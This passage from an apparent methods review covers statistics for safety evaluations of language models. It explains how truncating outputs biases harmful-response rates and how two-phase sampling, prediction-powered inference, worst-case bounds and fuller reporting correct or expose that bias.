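How early a detector flags a response also depends on its threshold. On InternLM's responses to WildGuard prompts, with both thresholds at 0.5, the median first flag came 17.0% of the way through a response for TRACE and 10.8% for Kelp. Garg, Yu and colleagues then set each threshold to limit false alarms on validation data to at most 5%. The medians moved to 27.9% for TRACE and 3.7% for Kelp, although the two detectors caught almost the same share of harmful responses. They warn that a score crossing the threshold does not mark the token where harm begins, since they had no labels for that point.

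A very early flag may even be a reaction to the prompt. Lenin and colleagues found that only 2.2% of the unsafe responses in their original training data had any safe text before the harm. A detector can do well on such data by judging the request and ignoring the answer. When they tested a detector trained on this data with pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. They then trained it further on 106,043 new responses, in which about half of the unsafe ones turned harmful partway through. After they averaged the old and new versions of the detector, its average F1 across six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell by 38%. The developers made these measurements themselves, but any evaluator can easily copy the paired test.

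Early detection is also easier when harm recurs. In the data behind *From Judgment to Interference*, about 46% of the sentences in a typical set of harmful responses were harmful, and harmful words were spread roughly evenly from beginning to end. A detector that misses one harmful passage can therefore catch another soon after. But the kettle response contains no harm before token 150, so even a detector that does well on benchmarks cannot correctly flag harm before then.

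### Full scores for a random sample

Early stopping still pays for every safe-looking output in full. Two-phase sampling pays for only some of them. The evaluator gives each of $N$ outputs a truncated score $Z$, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. The evaluator then draws $n$ of these outputs at random and gives each one a full-output score $Y$ as well. The estimated full-output rate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in s}(Y_j - Z_j)$$

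where $s$ is the random sample. The average of $Z$ over all $N$ outputs is the truncated rate. The average of $Y - Z$ over the sample estimates the truncation error with its sign reversed, so adding it removes the error on average.

To find the uncertainty, it helps to write the estimate another way. Let $\bar{Y}_N$ be the rate that the evaluator would have found by scoring all $N$ outputs in full, and let $D = Y - Z$. Then

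$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y}_N + (\bar{D}_n - \bar{D}_N)$$

The part in brackets is the error from measuring the difference on $n$ outputs instead of all $N$. Because the sample is random, this error averages zero whatever the value of $\bar{Y}_N$. The two variances therefore add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{N} + \left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{N}\right)\mathrm{Var}(Y-Z)$$

If $n = N$, only $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/N$ remains, which is the variance of ordinary full scoring.

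Suppose Model A answers 5,000 prompts and the evaluator scores 500 of the outputs in full. In the earlier table, Model A's truncated rate is 9%. At the rates in that table, a typical sample contains 20 outputs that are harmful only in full and 5 that are harmful only when truncated. The correction is therefore 15 in 500, or 3 percentage points, which raises the estimate to 12%.

The variance of $Y$ is $0.12 \times 0.88 = 0.1056$. The verdict changes on 5% of outputs and the average change is 0.03, so the variance of $Y - Z$ is $0.05 - 0.03^2 = 0.0491$. The table compares four ways of estimating the rate.

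| Method | Expected estimate | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated scores on 5,000 | 9% | 0.40 | 8.2% to 9.8% |
| Full scores on 500 | 12% | 1.45 | 9.2% to 14.8% |
| Combined estimate | 12% | 1.05 | 9.9% to 14.1% |
| Full scores on 5,000 | 12% | 0.46 | 11.1% to 12.9% |

The truncated scores give the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true rate of 12%. The combined estimate is as precise as one from about 960 full scores. Adding more truncated scores soon stops helping. With 50,000 of them and the same 500 full scores, the standard error is still 1.00.

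The same correction works for early stopping. Suppose the judge reads Model A's 5,000 outputs at 150 tokens, stops the 450 it judges unsafe, and reads the rest again at the end. The evaluator then lets a random 100 of the 450 finish. If 11 turn out to be safe, about 11% of the early verdicts are wrong, and correcting for this lowers the measured rate from 13% to about 12%. The standard error is about 0.52 points, close to the 0.46 for full scoring.

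### How costs set the sample size

At automatic-judging prices, the 5,000-output design gives a less precise estimate than spending the same money on full scoring alone. Scoring 4,500 outputs at 150 tokens and 500 in full costs about \$14.17 at the prices used earlier. That would pay for about 1,660 outputs scored in full, with a standard error of 0.80 points instead of 1.05.

Let $c_Z$ be the cost of one truncated score and $c_Y$ the extra cost of a full score. If $\mathrm{Var}(Y-Z)$ is smaller than $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, the most efficient share to score in full is

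$$\frac{n}{N} = \sqrt{\frac{c_Z}{c_Y}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-Z)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)-\mathrm{Var}(Y-Z)}}$$

or all of the outputs if this exceeds 1. In the example, a truncated score costs 0.22 cents and a full score adds 0.63 cents, so the best share is about 55%. Even with that share, two-phase sampling costs only about 8% less than full scoring for the same precision.

The result changes when the better score requires human labels. Suppose $Z$ is an automatic verdict on the full output and $Y$ is a human label, and that the two differ as often as Model A's truncated and full scores did. For each output, the automatic verdict costs about 0.85 cents, including generation, and three human labels cost \$1.50. The best share of outputs to label is then about 7%, or 350 in 5,000. Scoring 5,000 outputs automatically and having people label 500 of them costs about \$793. Human labels alone would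 cost about \$1,450 for the same precision.

Two-phase sampling also makes sense when the truncated scores have already been paid for. An evaluator who has 5,000 of them can score 500 outputs in full for about \$4.27. Using the truncated scores as well reduces the standard error from 1.45 to 1.05 points at no further cost.

An evaluator who already has the complete responses seldom needs to score only a sample of them. In tests of a method that edits the model's internal activations to reduce harm, Garg, Yu and colleagues let responses run to 2,048 tokens but gave HarmBench's classifier only the first 512. On one set of Qwen prompts, the measured attack success rate fell from 87.3% to 30.6%. If the edits sometimes delay harm past token 512 instead of preventing it, that drop overstates the true reduction. The set had only 284 harmful prompts, so judging every full response would be simpler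 than drawing a sample.

### Sampling more where late harm is likely

Much of a simple random sample consists of outputs that end before the cut, so full scoring cannot change their scores. In the cost example, 70% of outputs end before the 150-token cut, so a random sample of 500 contains only about 150 longer outputs.

Drawing all 500 from the 1,500 longer outputs cuts the standard error from 1.05 to 0.63 points. The correction then has to be multiplied by 0.3, because the longer outputs make up 30% of the total. Since all 500 outputs run past the window, the extra tokens cost about \$10.50, compared with \$3.15 for the simple random sample.

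The evaluator can go further if some prompts are likely to delay the harm, such as those that put the harmful request second in a list of tasks. For groups of outputs with sizes $N_h$, the most efficient sample sizes follow

$$n_h \propto \frac{N_h\,\sigma_h}{\sqrt{c_h}}$$

where $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of $Y - Z$ within the group and $c_h$ is the cost of one more full score there. A small pilot can supply rough values.

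Each sampled output then needs a weight equal to the number of outputs it stands for. Suppose 300 of Model A's 1,500 longer outputs answer list prompts and 1,200 answer other prompts:

| Group | Outputs | Sampled | Weight | Net change in sample | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List prompts | 300 | 100 | 3 | +40 | +120 |
| Other prompts | 1,200 | 240 | 5 | +6 | +30 |

The net change is the number of outputs that become harmful when scored in full, minus the number that become safe. The weighted total is 150 outputs in 5,000, which gives the correct figure of 3 points. Without the weights, the estimated correction would be about 4.1 points, because the sample contains too many list prompts.

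The standard error is 0.69 points with 340 full scores. Drawing 340 at random from all the longer outputs would give 0.73, so most of the gain comes from skipping outputs that ended before the cut. Dividing the longer outputs into groups helps more when late harm is concentrated in a few groups. The evaluator needs to sample from every group that could contain a changed verdict, even one that looks safe, because the estimate will miss any late harm in a skipped group.

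### Correcting a model judge with human labels

The two-phase estimator is a case of prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2023. PPI uses an easily obtained prediction for every case and a smaller set of trusted labels to measure the prediction's average error. The two-phase estimator uses the truncated score as the prediction. Most recent work on language models instead uses a model judge's verdict, and people supply the trusted labels.

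*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses the method to score rankings. It corrects the judges' bias statistically, whereas many researchers try to build better judges. More judged examples then reduce the random error without adding bias, but the number of trusted labels limits how far this error can fall, as with Model A.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance when the trusted labels come from a separate set of cases. In the notation used here, it is

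$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-Z)}{n}$$

With 5,000 truncated scores and 500 other outputs scored both truncated and in full, the standard error for Model A is 1.07 points. It falls to 1.05 if the 500 are chosen from the 5,000. The formulas for the two cases are easy to confuse, but the choice makes little difference when the sample is a small share of the total.

A poor prediction can make the estimate worse than the trusted labels alone. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are harmful, and a truncated score catches them all but also flags 2% of outputs wrongly. The variance of $Y - Z$ is 0.0196, about twice the 0.0099 variance of $Y$. The evaluator can protect against this by giving the truncated scores a weight $\lambda$:

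$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in s}(Y_j - \lambda Z_j), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z)}{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the truncated scores carry no information, $\lambda$ is zero and the estimate is the average full score in the sample. For Model A, $\lambda$ is about 0.84, and the standard error falls slightly, to 1.03 points.

Another kind of correction uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful outputs it flags, and its specificity, the share of safe outputs it passes:

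$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\bar{Z} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Model A's 150-token score has a sensitivity of 66.7% (80 of 120) and a specificity of 98.9% (870 of 880). Correcting for these rates again changes 9% to 12%. This correction can still work when harm becomes more common, as long as the two error rates stay the same. If new prompts raised the model's true rate to 30%, the truncated rate would be about 20.8%. The formula would correct that to 30%, while adding the old 3 points would give 23.8%.

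*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops a bias-corrected estimate with confidence intervals and an algorithm that decides how many labels to collect for each type of response. It reports that, under an assumption about the judge, the estimate remains unbiased when the labelled cases differ from the test cases. Such an assumption is risky for a truncated score because the score's sensitivity depends on when harm appears, which can change with the model, the prompt or the safety training.

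### How the correction can fail

A correction measured on one model can be wrong for another. Model B's truncated and full-output rates were both 10%. Adding Model A's 3-point correction would give 13%, and using Model A's sensitivity and specificity would give 13.5%. Each model in a comparison, and each new version of a model, needs its own sample.

The sample must also be random. The first 500 prompts in a file may all concern one topic, and outputs chosen because they look interesting are likely to be unusual. Choosing the sample with a recorded random seed, before anyone sees the scores, avoids both problems. Sampled outputs must run to the end even when an early check flags them, so that evaluators can detect late recovery.

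Missing verdicts can make a random sample unrepresentative. Suppose the judge fails on 25 of the 500 sampled outputs because they are too long, and 10 of these contain harm only after the cutoff. Of the remaining 475, 10 are judged harmful only in full and 5 only when truncated. The correction shrinks from 3 points to about 1, and the estimate falls to about 10%. The evaluator should have people read the failed cases.

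The combined estimate also includes every error in the full score. With the earlier judge that finds only 28 of every 40 cases of late harm, the estimate for Model A is 10.8%, no matter how large the sample is. Evaluators can measure that error by having people label some of the full outputs.

Small samples can make the result look too certain. If verdicts change on 5% of outputs, a random sample of 50 has about an 8% chance of containing no changed verdict. The usual calculation would then give a correction of zero with no uncertainty, even though, by the earlier rule of $3/N$, verdicts could still change on up to 6% of outputs.

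*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) tested PPI for ranking models when only 5% of the items had trusted labels. On two of the three benchmarks, PPI's 95% intervals contained the true result about 89% of the time. The uncertainty ranges for those rates included 95%, so this is only weak evidence that the intervals miss the true result too often.

Finally, the unit sampled for full scoring must be the unit that the reported rate counts. In the study of rankings, people labelled individual documents but the score applied to a whole query, so the researchers had to adapt the standard method. The same problem arises in safety evaluations that generate ten outputs per prompt and count the prompt as harmful if any output is harmful. Scoring one output per prompt in full cannot correct that rate. The simplest solution is to sample whole prompts, score all ten outputs of each in full, and calculate $Y$ and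 $Z$ once per prompt.

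## Deciding whether a truncated result can be the headline, and reporting it

A truncated score is easier to produce than a corrected estimate and is good enough for some purposes, most clearly debugging. When debugging, the evaluator wants to know whether the prompts reach the model in the right format, whether the judge returns readable labels and whether an attack ever gets past a refusal. The first 150 tokens of a few dozen outputs are usually enough to check this, and a wrong verdict wastes only a few minutes. Truncation does miss faults that appear only at the end of an output, such as a reasoning trace that never finishes.

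Truncated scores also help with screening, for example to choose five of 40 versions of a model for full testing. But picking the lowest scores favours versions whose harm comes after the cut as well as versions that do less harm. The more versions the evaluator screens, the more likely it is that the lowest scorer ranked first partly because its harm came late. The chosen versions therefore need full scores before anyone reports a number for them. A few of the rejected versions should get full scores too, in case truncation penalised versions that start to comply and then recover.

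Large truncation errors can leave a ranking of models unchanged if they are similar for every model, but unequal errors can reverse it. *TAF-MED* gives a rough idea of the risk, although it concerns conversations cut after the first response. Eight models each held 500 three-turn conversations with a user who wanted medication to treat a serious illness without a doctor. The first response was unsafe in 26.4% of conversations, and at least one of the three was unsafe in 71.6%. The researchers ranked the models by how often the first response was unsafe, then by how often a safe first response led to an unsafe one later. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.81 and disagreed on four of 28 pairs of models. Scoring only the first response therefore ordered the models fairly well, but it greatly understated how many conversations became unsafe.

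An estimated rate takes on the whole truncation error, so it needs either a check that the error is small or a two-phase correction.

The direction of the error matters for a release decision. Suppose a developer will release a model only if its harmful-response rate is below 5%. If any harmful passage makes an output harmful, and the judge is right about the text it reads, truncation can lower the measured rate but not raise it. Sampling error aside, a truncated rate of 8% is then enough to hold the model back, but a rate of 3% is not enough to release it, because harmful text after the cutoff could take the full rate past 5%.

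### A test for headline use

A truncated rate can be the headline result if the evaluator shows that the truncation error is too small to change the conclusion. As in a length sweep, the 95% interval for the error has to lie wholly inside a tolerance set in advance. The evaluator has to show this in a random sample of full outputs from every model and every type of prompt in the comparison.

The acceptable truncation error depends on the claim. Suppose a report claims that a rate is below 5%, and the truncated rate is 3% with a sampling error of ±1 point. The claim holds only if truncation hides less than 1 further point. If the claim is that one model is 4 points safer than another, errors of 2 points in opposite directions would erase the difference, so the truncation error for each model must be below 2 points.

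An evaluator who sets the tolerance after seeing the results can always choose one that the results pass. *SafeStart* avoided this for its 889 extra requests by fixing the analysis on 28 October 2026, before generating any responses to them. It also published a digital fingerprint of the analysis script, which would no longer match if anyone edited the script.

When harm is rare, a small sample is seldom enough to show that the truncated result is close enough to the full-output result to be the headline. Suppose the evaluator scores 300 outputs both ways and no verdict changes. By the earlier rule of $3/N$, truncation could still change up to about 1% of verdicts. That is close enough if the harmful-response rate is 30%, but if the truncated rate is 1%, the full rate could be 2%, double the headline figure. To meet a tolerance of 0.2 percentage points, the evaluator would need about 1,500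 outputs with no changed verdicts.

Sampling only outputs that run past the window helps here too. If 30% of outputs are longer than the window, finding no changed verdicts in a sample of 300 of them limits the error to about 0.3 percentage points.

When some verdicts do change, the sample has to be larger. If a share $d$ of verdicts changes, in equal numbers each way, the interval fits inside a tolerance of $\tau$ only if

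$$n \ge \frac{3.84\,d}{\tau^2}$$

A tolerance of 1 point requires a sample of about 770 outputs if 2% of verdicts change and 1,920 if 5% do. The sample has to be larger if more verdicts change in one direction than in the other.

These numbers apply to each group. Suppose an evaluator compares three models on four types of prompt, with 500 prompts of each type. Testing 300 outputs in each of the 12 groups means running 3,600 of the 6,000 outputs to the end. At the prices used earlier, the truncated scores and the test cost about \$36, while full scores for all the outputs cost about \$51. Saving \$15 doesn't justify publishing a less accurate number. The test is worth running when the evaluator will use the same window on many more outputs than the sample contains, or when people read the outputs.

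A group that fails needs full scores or a two-phase correction. Dropping it from the results would leave only the groups that passed, and some of those may have passed by luck.

### Comparing truncation with a repeat run

An evaluator can also check whether raising the token limit changes the results more than rerunning the evaluation at the same limit does. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, did this for mathematics problems. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, they sampled 128 answers from a small Qwen model to each of 1,023 problems and listed the problems it solved no more than about 10% of the time. They then repeated the process with a limit of 5,120 tokens.

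Chakma and colleagues compared two lists by dividing the number of problems on both by the number on at least one, so identical lists score 1. The lists from the two limits scored 0.898 (95% interval 0.864 to 0.931). Two lists from separate runs at the same limit scored 0.877 (0.840 to 0.913). The higher limit reduced the share of cut-off answers from 9.6% to 3.2%, but it changed the list no more than a repeat run did. They apply this result only to evaluation. They also trained their models with the 1,024-token limit, and the comparison does not show how a higher limit would have affected training.

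A safety evaluator can use this method by generating full outputs twice and counting the verdicts that differ between the runs. If truncation changes fewer verdicts than rerunning does, a list of harmful prompts based on truncated scores is about as reliable as a list from any single run can be.

The comparison gives weaker support for a rate. Suppose two full runs of 1,000 prompts differ on 60 verdicts, 30 in each direction, so both runs give the same rate. Truncation changes only 40 verdicts, but all 40 go from harmful to safe, and the rate falls by 4 points. The comparison is also easier to pass when the evaluation is noisy, because a large difference between repeat runs allows a large truncation error. For a headline rate, the net change must still be within the tolerance.

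### Worst-case bounds for unfinished outputs

Some outputs will reach even a generous length limit. The evaluator who can't rerun them can score them all in the way that most weakens the conclusion, to show how much they could change it.

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, did this for a measure of mathematical reasoning. The measure counts a problem as solved only if a judge approves the reasoning behind at least one correct answer. The gap between this score and the score for correct answers alone is meant to reveal right answers with faulty reasoning. When the models reasoned before answering, the gap averaged 5.7 points at 64 attempts per problem, with a Gemma model as the judge.

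But the judge reached its own token limit on 33 to 54% of its judgments of the Qwen models' solutions, usually without giving a verdict. A missing verdict cannot count as an approval, so it can only widen the gap. When Taşaltı and colleagues counted every unfinished judgment as an approval, the gap shrank by 92.7%, to about 0.4 points. Some of those judgments would have ended in rejection, so the limit could explain at most 92.7% of the gap. A second judge, which hit its limit less often, found a gap of only 1.4 points on the same solutions.

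The same method gives a range for a harmful-response rate. Let $H$ be the number of outputs that already contain harm and $U$ the number that reached the limit with no harm so far. If any harmful passage makes an output harmful, then

$$\frac{H}{N} \le \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{full}} \le \frac{H+U}{N}$$

Suppose Model E answers 1,000 prompts. It finishes 940 outputs, 47 of them harmful, and reaches the limit on the other 60, of which 12 are already harmful. There are then 59 harmful outputs ($H$) and 48 truncated outputs that are not yet harmful ($U$), so the rate is between 5.9% and 10.7%. If the judge assesses the whole answer, it might have scored the 12 as harmless had they finished, so the lower bound falls to 4.7%.

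Whether Model E's rate is below 8% depends on the missing text. The evaluator also can't quite rule out a rate above 12%, because the bounds of 5.9% and 10.7% account for the missing text but not for sampling error. Going from the lower end of the 95% interval around 5.9% to the upper end of the one around 10.7% gives a range of 4.4% to 12.6%.

The bounds can still be enough to show which model is safer. If Model F's rate is at least 14.0%, Model E is safer by at least 3.3 points on these outputs. With 1,000 independent outputs from each model, the 95% interval for that worst-case difference runs from 0.4 to 6.2 points, so Model E's advantage holds after accounting for both truncation and sampling error.

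A small share of unfinished outputs can have a larger effect when a score combines several outputs. The unfinished responses in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* could change one score for groups of related answers by 3.3 points, compared with 2.1 for single answers. In a safety test, an evaluator might generate ten outputs for each of 1,000 prompts and count a prompt as harmful if any of its outputs is harmful. If 2% of the outputs are unfinished and each belongs to a different prompt, 20% of the prompts have an unfinished output.

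Some calculations described as worst cases are only estimates. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) multiplies the share of cut-off outputs by the difference in pass rate between cut-off and complete outputs, and flags results of 0.04 or more. This product estimates how much the overall pass rate would change if the cut-off outputs had passed as often as the complete ones. That is a reasonable guess, but the actual change could be larger. Suppose 10% of outputs are cut off, and 60% of those pass, compared with 80% of the complete ones. The product is 2 points, but the overall pass rate would fall by 6 points if every pass among the cut-off outputs were wrong.

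The width of the range equals the share of outputs that are unfinished and still look safe. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) recommends keeping the share of cut-off answers below 5%, after token limits cut off 65% of answers on one of its benchmarks and 57% on another. A range 5 points wide may be acceptable around a harmful-response rate of 40% but is too wide to be informative around a rate of 1%. The simplest solution is to raise the token limit until the unfinished share is well below the tolerance.

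### Changes that void the test

A window that passes for one combination of model, prompts, judge and settings may not pass for another. The 1,024-token limit hardly affected the list for Chakma and colleagues' main model, but it was far too short for a larger model in the same family. The software could not find a final answer in 9.8% of the main model's responses and 79.4% of the larger model's. The researchers did not count the larger model as evidence because its results mostly reflected the limit.

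Turning on reasoning can change the result as much as switching models. Taşaltı and colleagues gave models the same 30 problems in English and Turkish, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Without reasoning, the models solved 91.7% in English and 88.3% in Turkish, given 64 attempts at each problem. With reasoning, they solved 40.0% in English and 85.0% in Turkish. The share of English answers that hit the limit rose from 27.9% to 86.7%, while the Turkish share reached only 39.9%.

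A new prompt format also needs a new test of the token limit. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) used models to write situation reports about disasters. In one step of the work on Hurricane Irma, a trial limit of 32,000 tokens cut off 25% of outputs when the prompt supplied a fixed structure and 8% when it did not. A limit of 48,000 cut off none of the fixed-structure outputs and 1.0% of all outputs.

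Changing the judge can change which outputs count as harmful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared eight attacks on three models. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong was the most successful attack under a phrase-matching rule (96.0%) and the least successful under a language model judge (2.7%). In one set of 50 responses, 31 only translated the request back into English. A truncation window that passes with the phrase-matching rule could easily fail with the language model judge.

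A new version of a benchmark may change several of these at once. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe responses by 7.57 percentage points on average, compared with 19.8 in version 0.5. The two versions tested different models with different prompts, attacks and judges, so the fall does not show that models have become more resistant. A window that passed on the old version would also not be safe to use on the new one without testing it on another sample.

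Fine-tuning, a new system prompt, a different sampling temperature or an added output filter also invalidates the test. A provider may also update a hosted model without changing its name, so the log should record the exact version and the date of each run.

### What to report

A reader needs enough information to work out what the judge saw and how the missing text could change the result. A report on a safety evaluation should give:

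- the exact model version, prompts, decoding settings and reasoning setting
- the generation limit for each model, with the tokenizer, and any limit on an agent's steps, time or cost
- the scoring window for each judge and human labeller, and which part of a long output the software removed
- the finish reasons, and the share of outputs cut off, for each model and type of prompt
- the number of outputs with no answer, and the number the judge failed to label
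- the rule for unfinished outputs, and the headline result under the opposite rule
- the truncated and full rates, the number of verdicts that changed in each direction, the interval and the tolerance
- where the full outputs and the judge's exact inputs are stored, and who can see them

Much of this overlaps with what *Inference for Reasoning Models* asks of any benchmark result, including the token limit, how outputs ended, the decoding settings and the uncertainty. The figures on truncation can fit in a short paragraph. For one model and one type of prompt, it might read:

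> We stopped 5,000 outputs at 512 tokens and judged 6.1% of them harmful. We let a random 2,000 of them continue to a limit of 4,096 tokens and judged them again. Nine became harmful and five became safe, a truncation error of −0.2 percentage points (95% interval −0.6 to +0.2). Four of the 2,000 reached the higher limit, and counting all four as harmful would make the error −0.4 points (−0.8 to 0.0). We had set a tolerance of 1 point before generating the outputs.

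*GVS5H* has a useful table that lists each coding model's limit, the number of runs that reached it, the number without code, how many of those were refusals, and the score with and without the runs without code. One Qwen model reached its limit in 150 of 500 runs, but only 35 of its runs contained no code. GPT-5.6-Terra never reached its limit, so its two scores were the same.

### Records that researchers could not recover

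Finish reasons are easy to save but can be impossible to reconstruct. The logs from Rajveer Singh Pall's financial-text study, *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, lacked them. To control costs, Pall had set different limits for the models, from 200 to 2,048 tokens. Of the 4,128 saved answers sent to the judge, 13.4% were exactly as long as the log's character limit. The share ranged from 0.3% for two models to 31.1% for another.

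The judging software had also shortened its inputs, which the original release did not disclose. After removing that limit, Pall had the judge rescore the 449 affected answers, and 52 verdicts changed, 19 from incorrect to correct and 33 from correct to incorrect. The net change of 14 was therefore much smaller than the number of wrong verdicts.

Pall then reran the models with a 512-token limit and complete logs. One of the 12 models was no longer available to new users, and five others had to run through a different service. Ten of the remaining 11 scores moved by no more than 4.2 points, and the other rose by 10.6. Because the limit, the log and sometimes the service all changed at once, the rerun could not show how much of the difference came from the original limits.

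In other studies, researchers have had to guess from indirect evidence. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) used a 1,000-token limit and did not log why responses ended. The researchers later found 110 responses that stopped without closing punctuation. They suspect that the limit affected Norwegian responses most, because models need more tokens to write Norwegian, and say that only a rerun could settle the question. Punctuation is a poor substitute for a finish reason, since a complete list may end without a full stop and a limit may cut a response off at the end of a sentence. The logs for *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, did not record the limit for runs before 21 August 2026, so the researchers assumed the provider's default.

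### Rules for outputs at the limit

A clear rule lets another evaluator reproduce the rate. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example. It studied inoculation prompting, which asks for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it later without being asked. Responses were limited to 4,096 tokens in one experiment and 2,048 in the rest.

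Dymkiewicz and colleagues classified every response as valid, uncertain or defective, and assessed responses that reached the limit separately from those that ended normally. A cut-off response could stay in the analysis if its content was interpretable. They excluded uncertain and defective responses from every calculation, but excluded a valid response with one missing score only from calculations that needed that score.

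These rules handle garbled text well, but they don't measure truncation error. A response cut off just before it recommends something dangerous can still be readable, so it would count as valid and harmless. Publishing the number of cut-off responses that stayed in the analysis would let readers calculate a worst-case bound.

*LatentMD* drops every output that reached the limit and calculates its rates from the rest. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, keeps such outputs in the total and gives them no credit. That rule is strict in a test of ability, but counting unfinished outputs as "not harmful" in a safety test is lenient.

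*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes this lenient choice explicit in its judge's instructions, which state that some responses stop at a token limit and that a response is safe if it contains no substantive harmful content yet. The resulting rate of harmful responses is a lower bound. A reader who knows how many of the responses judged safe reached the limit can add them to the harmful count to get the upper bound.

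### What safety evaluations disclose

Several recent safety studies report different length limits. *SafeStart* gave Llama Guard 3 at most 1,024 tokens of each answer and HarmBench's classifier at most 512. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) gave its judge up to 4,000 characters (roughly 1,000 tokens) when it rated how useful responses to 520 harmful requests would be to someone planning harm. *TAF-MED* allowed 2,000 tokens wherever the model's provider supported that setting.

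Readers also need the share of outputs that exceeded each limit, as they do with a length sweep. The 512-token generation limit mattered more than Llama Guard's longer window for most of the models in *SafeStart*.

*SafeStart* also reports how many of Llama Guard's verdicts were unreadable, a figure many evaluators could easily add. It counted unreadable verdicts as safe, which would be worrying if there were many, but there was only one among 213,816.

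Saved outputs are most useful when a result is hard to explain. In the MLCommons benchmark, three of the five large systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. The report gives three possible reasons and says the results cannot distinguish between them: the systems may not have understood the disguised requests, the judge may not have understood the responses, or the systems may have recognised the attacks. Reading a random sample of complete outputs could show whether the systems had refused, misunderstood or answered in a form the judge could not read.

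The same reporting list applies to a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. If the developer keeps the outputs private, outside readers cannot rescore them at a different length. The card then needs to include the length limits, the share of outputs cut off, and both the truncated and full-output scores. Without these, readers cannot tell whether a low harmful-response rate depends on where the outputs stopped.
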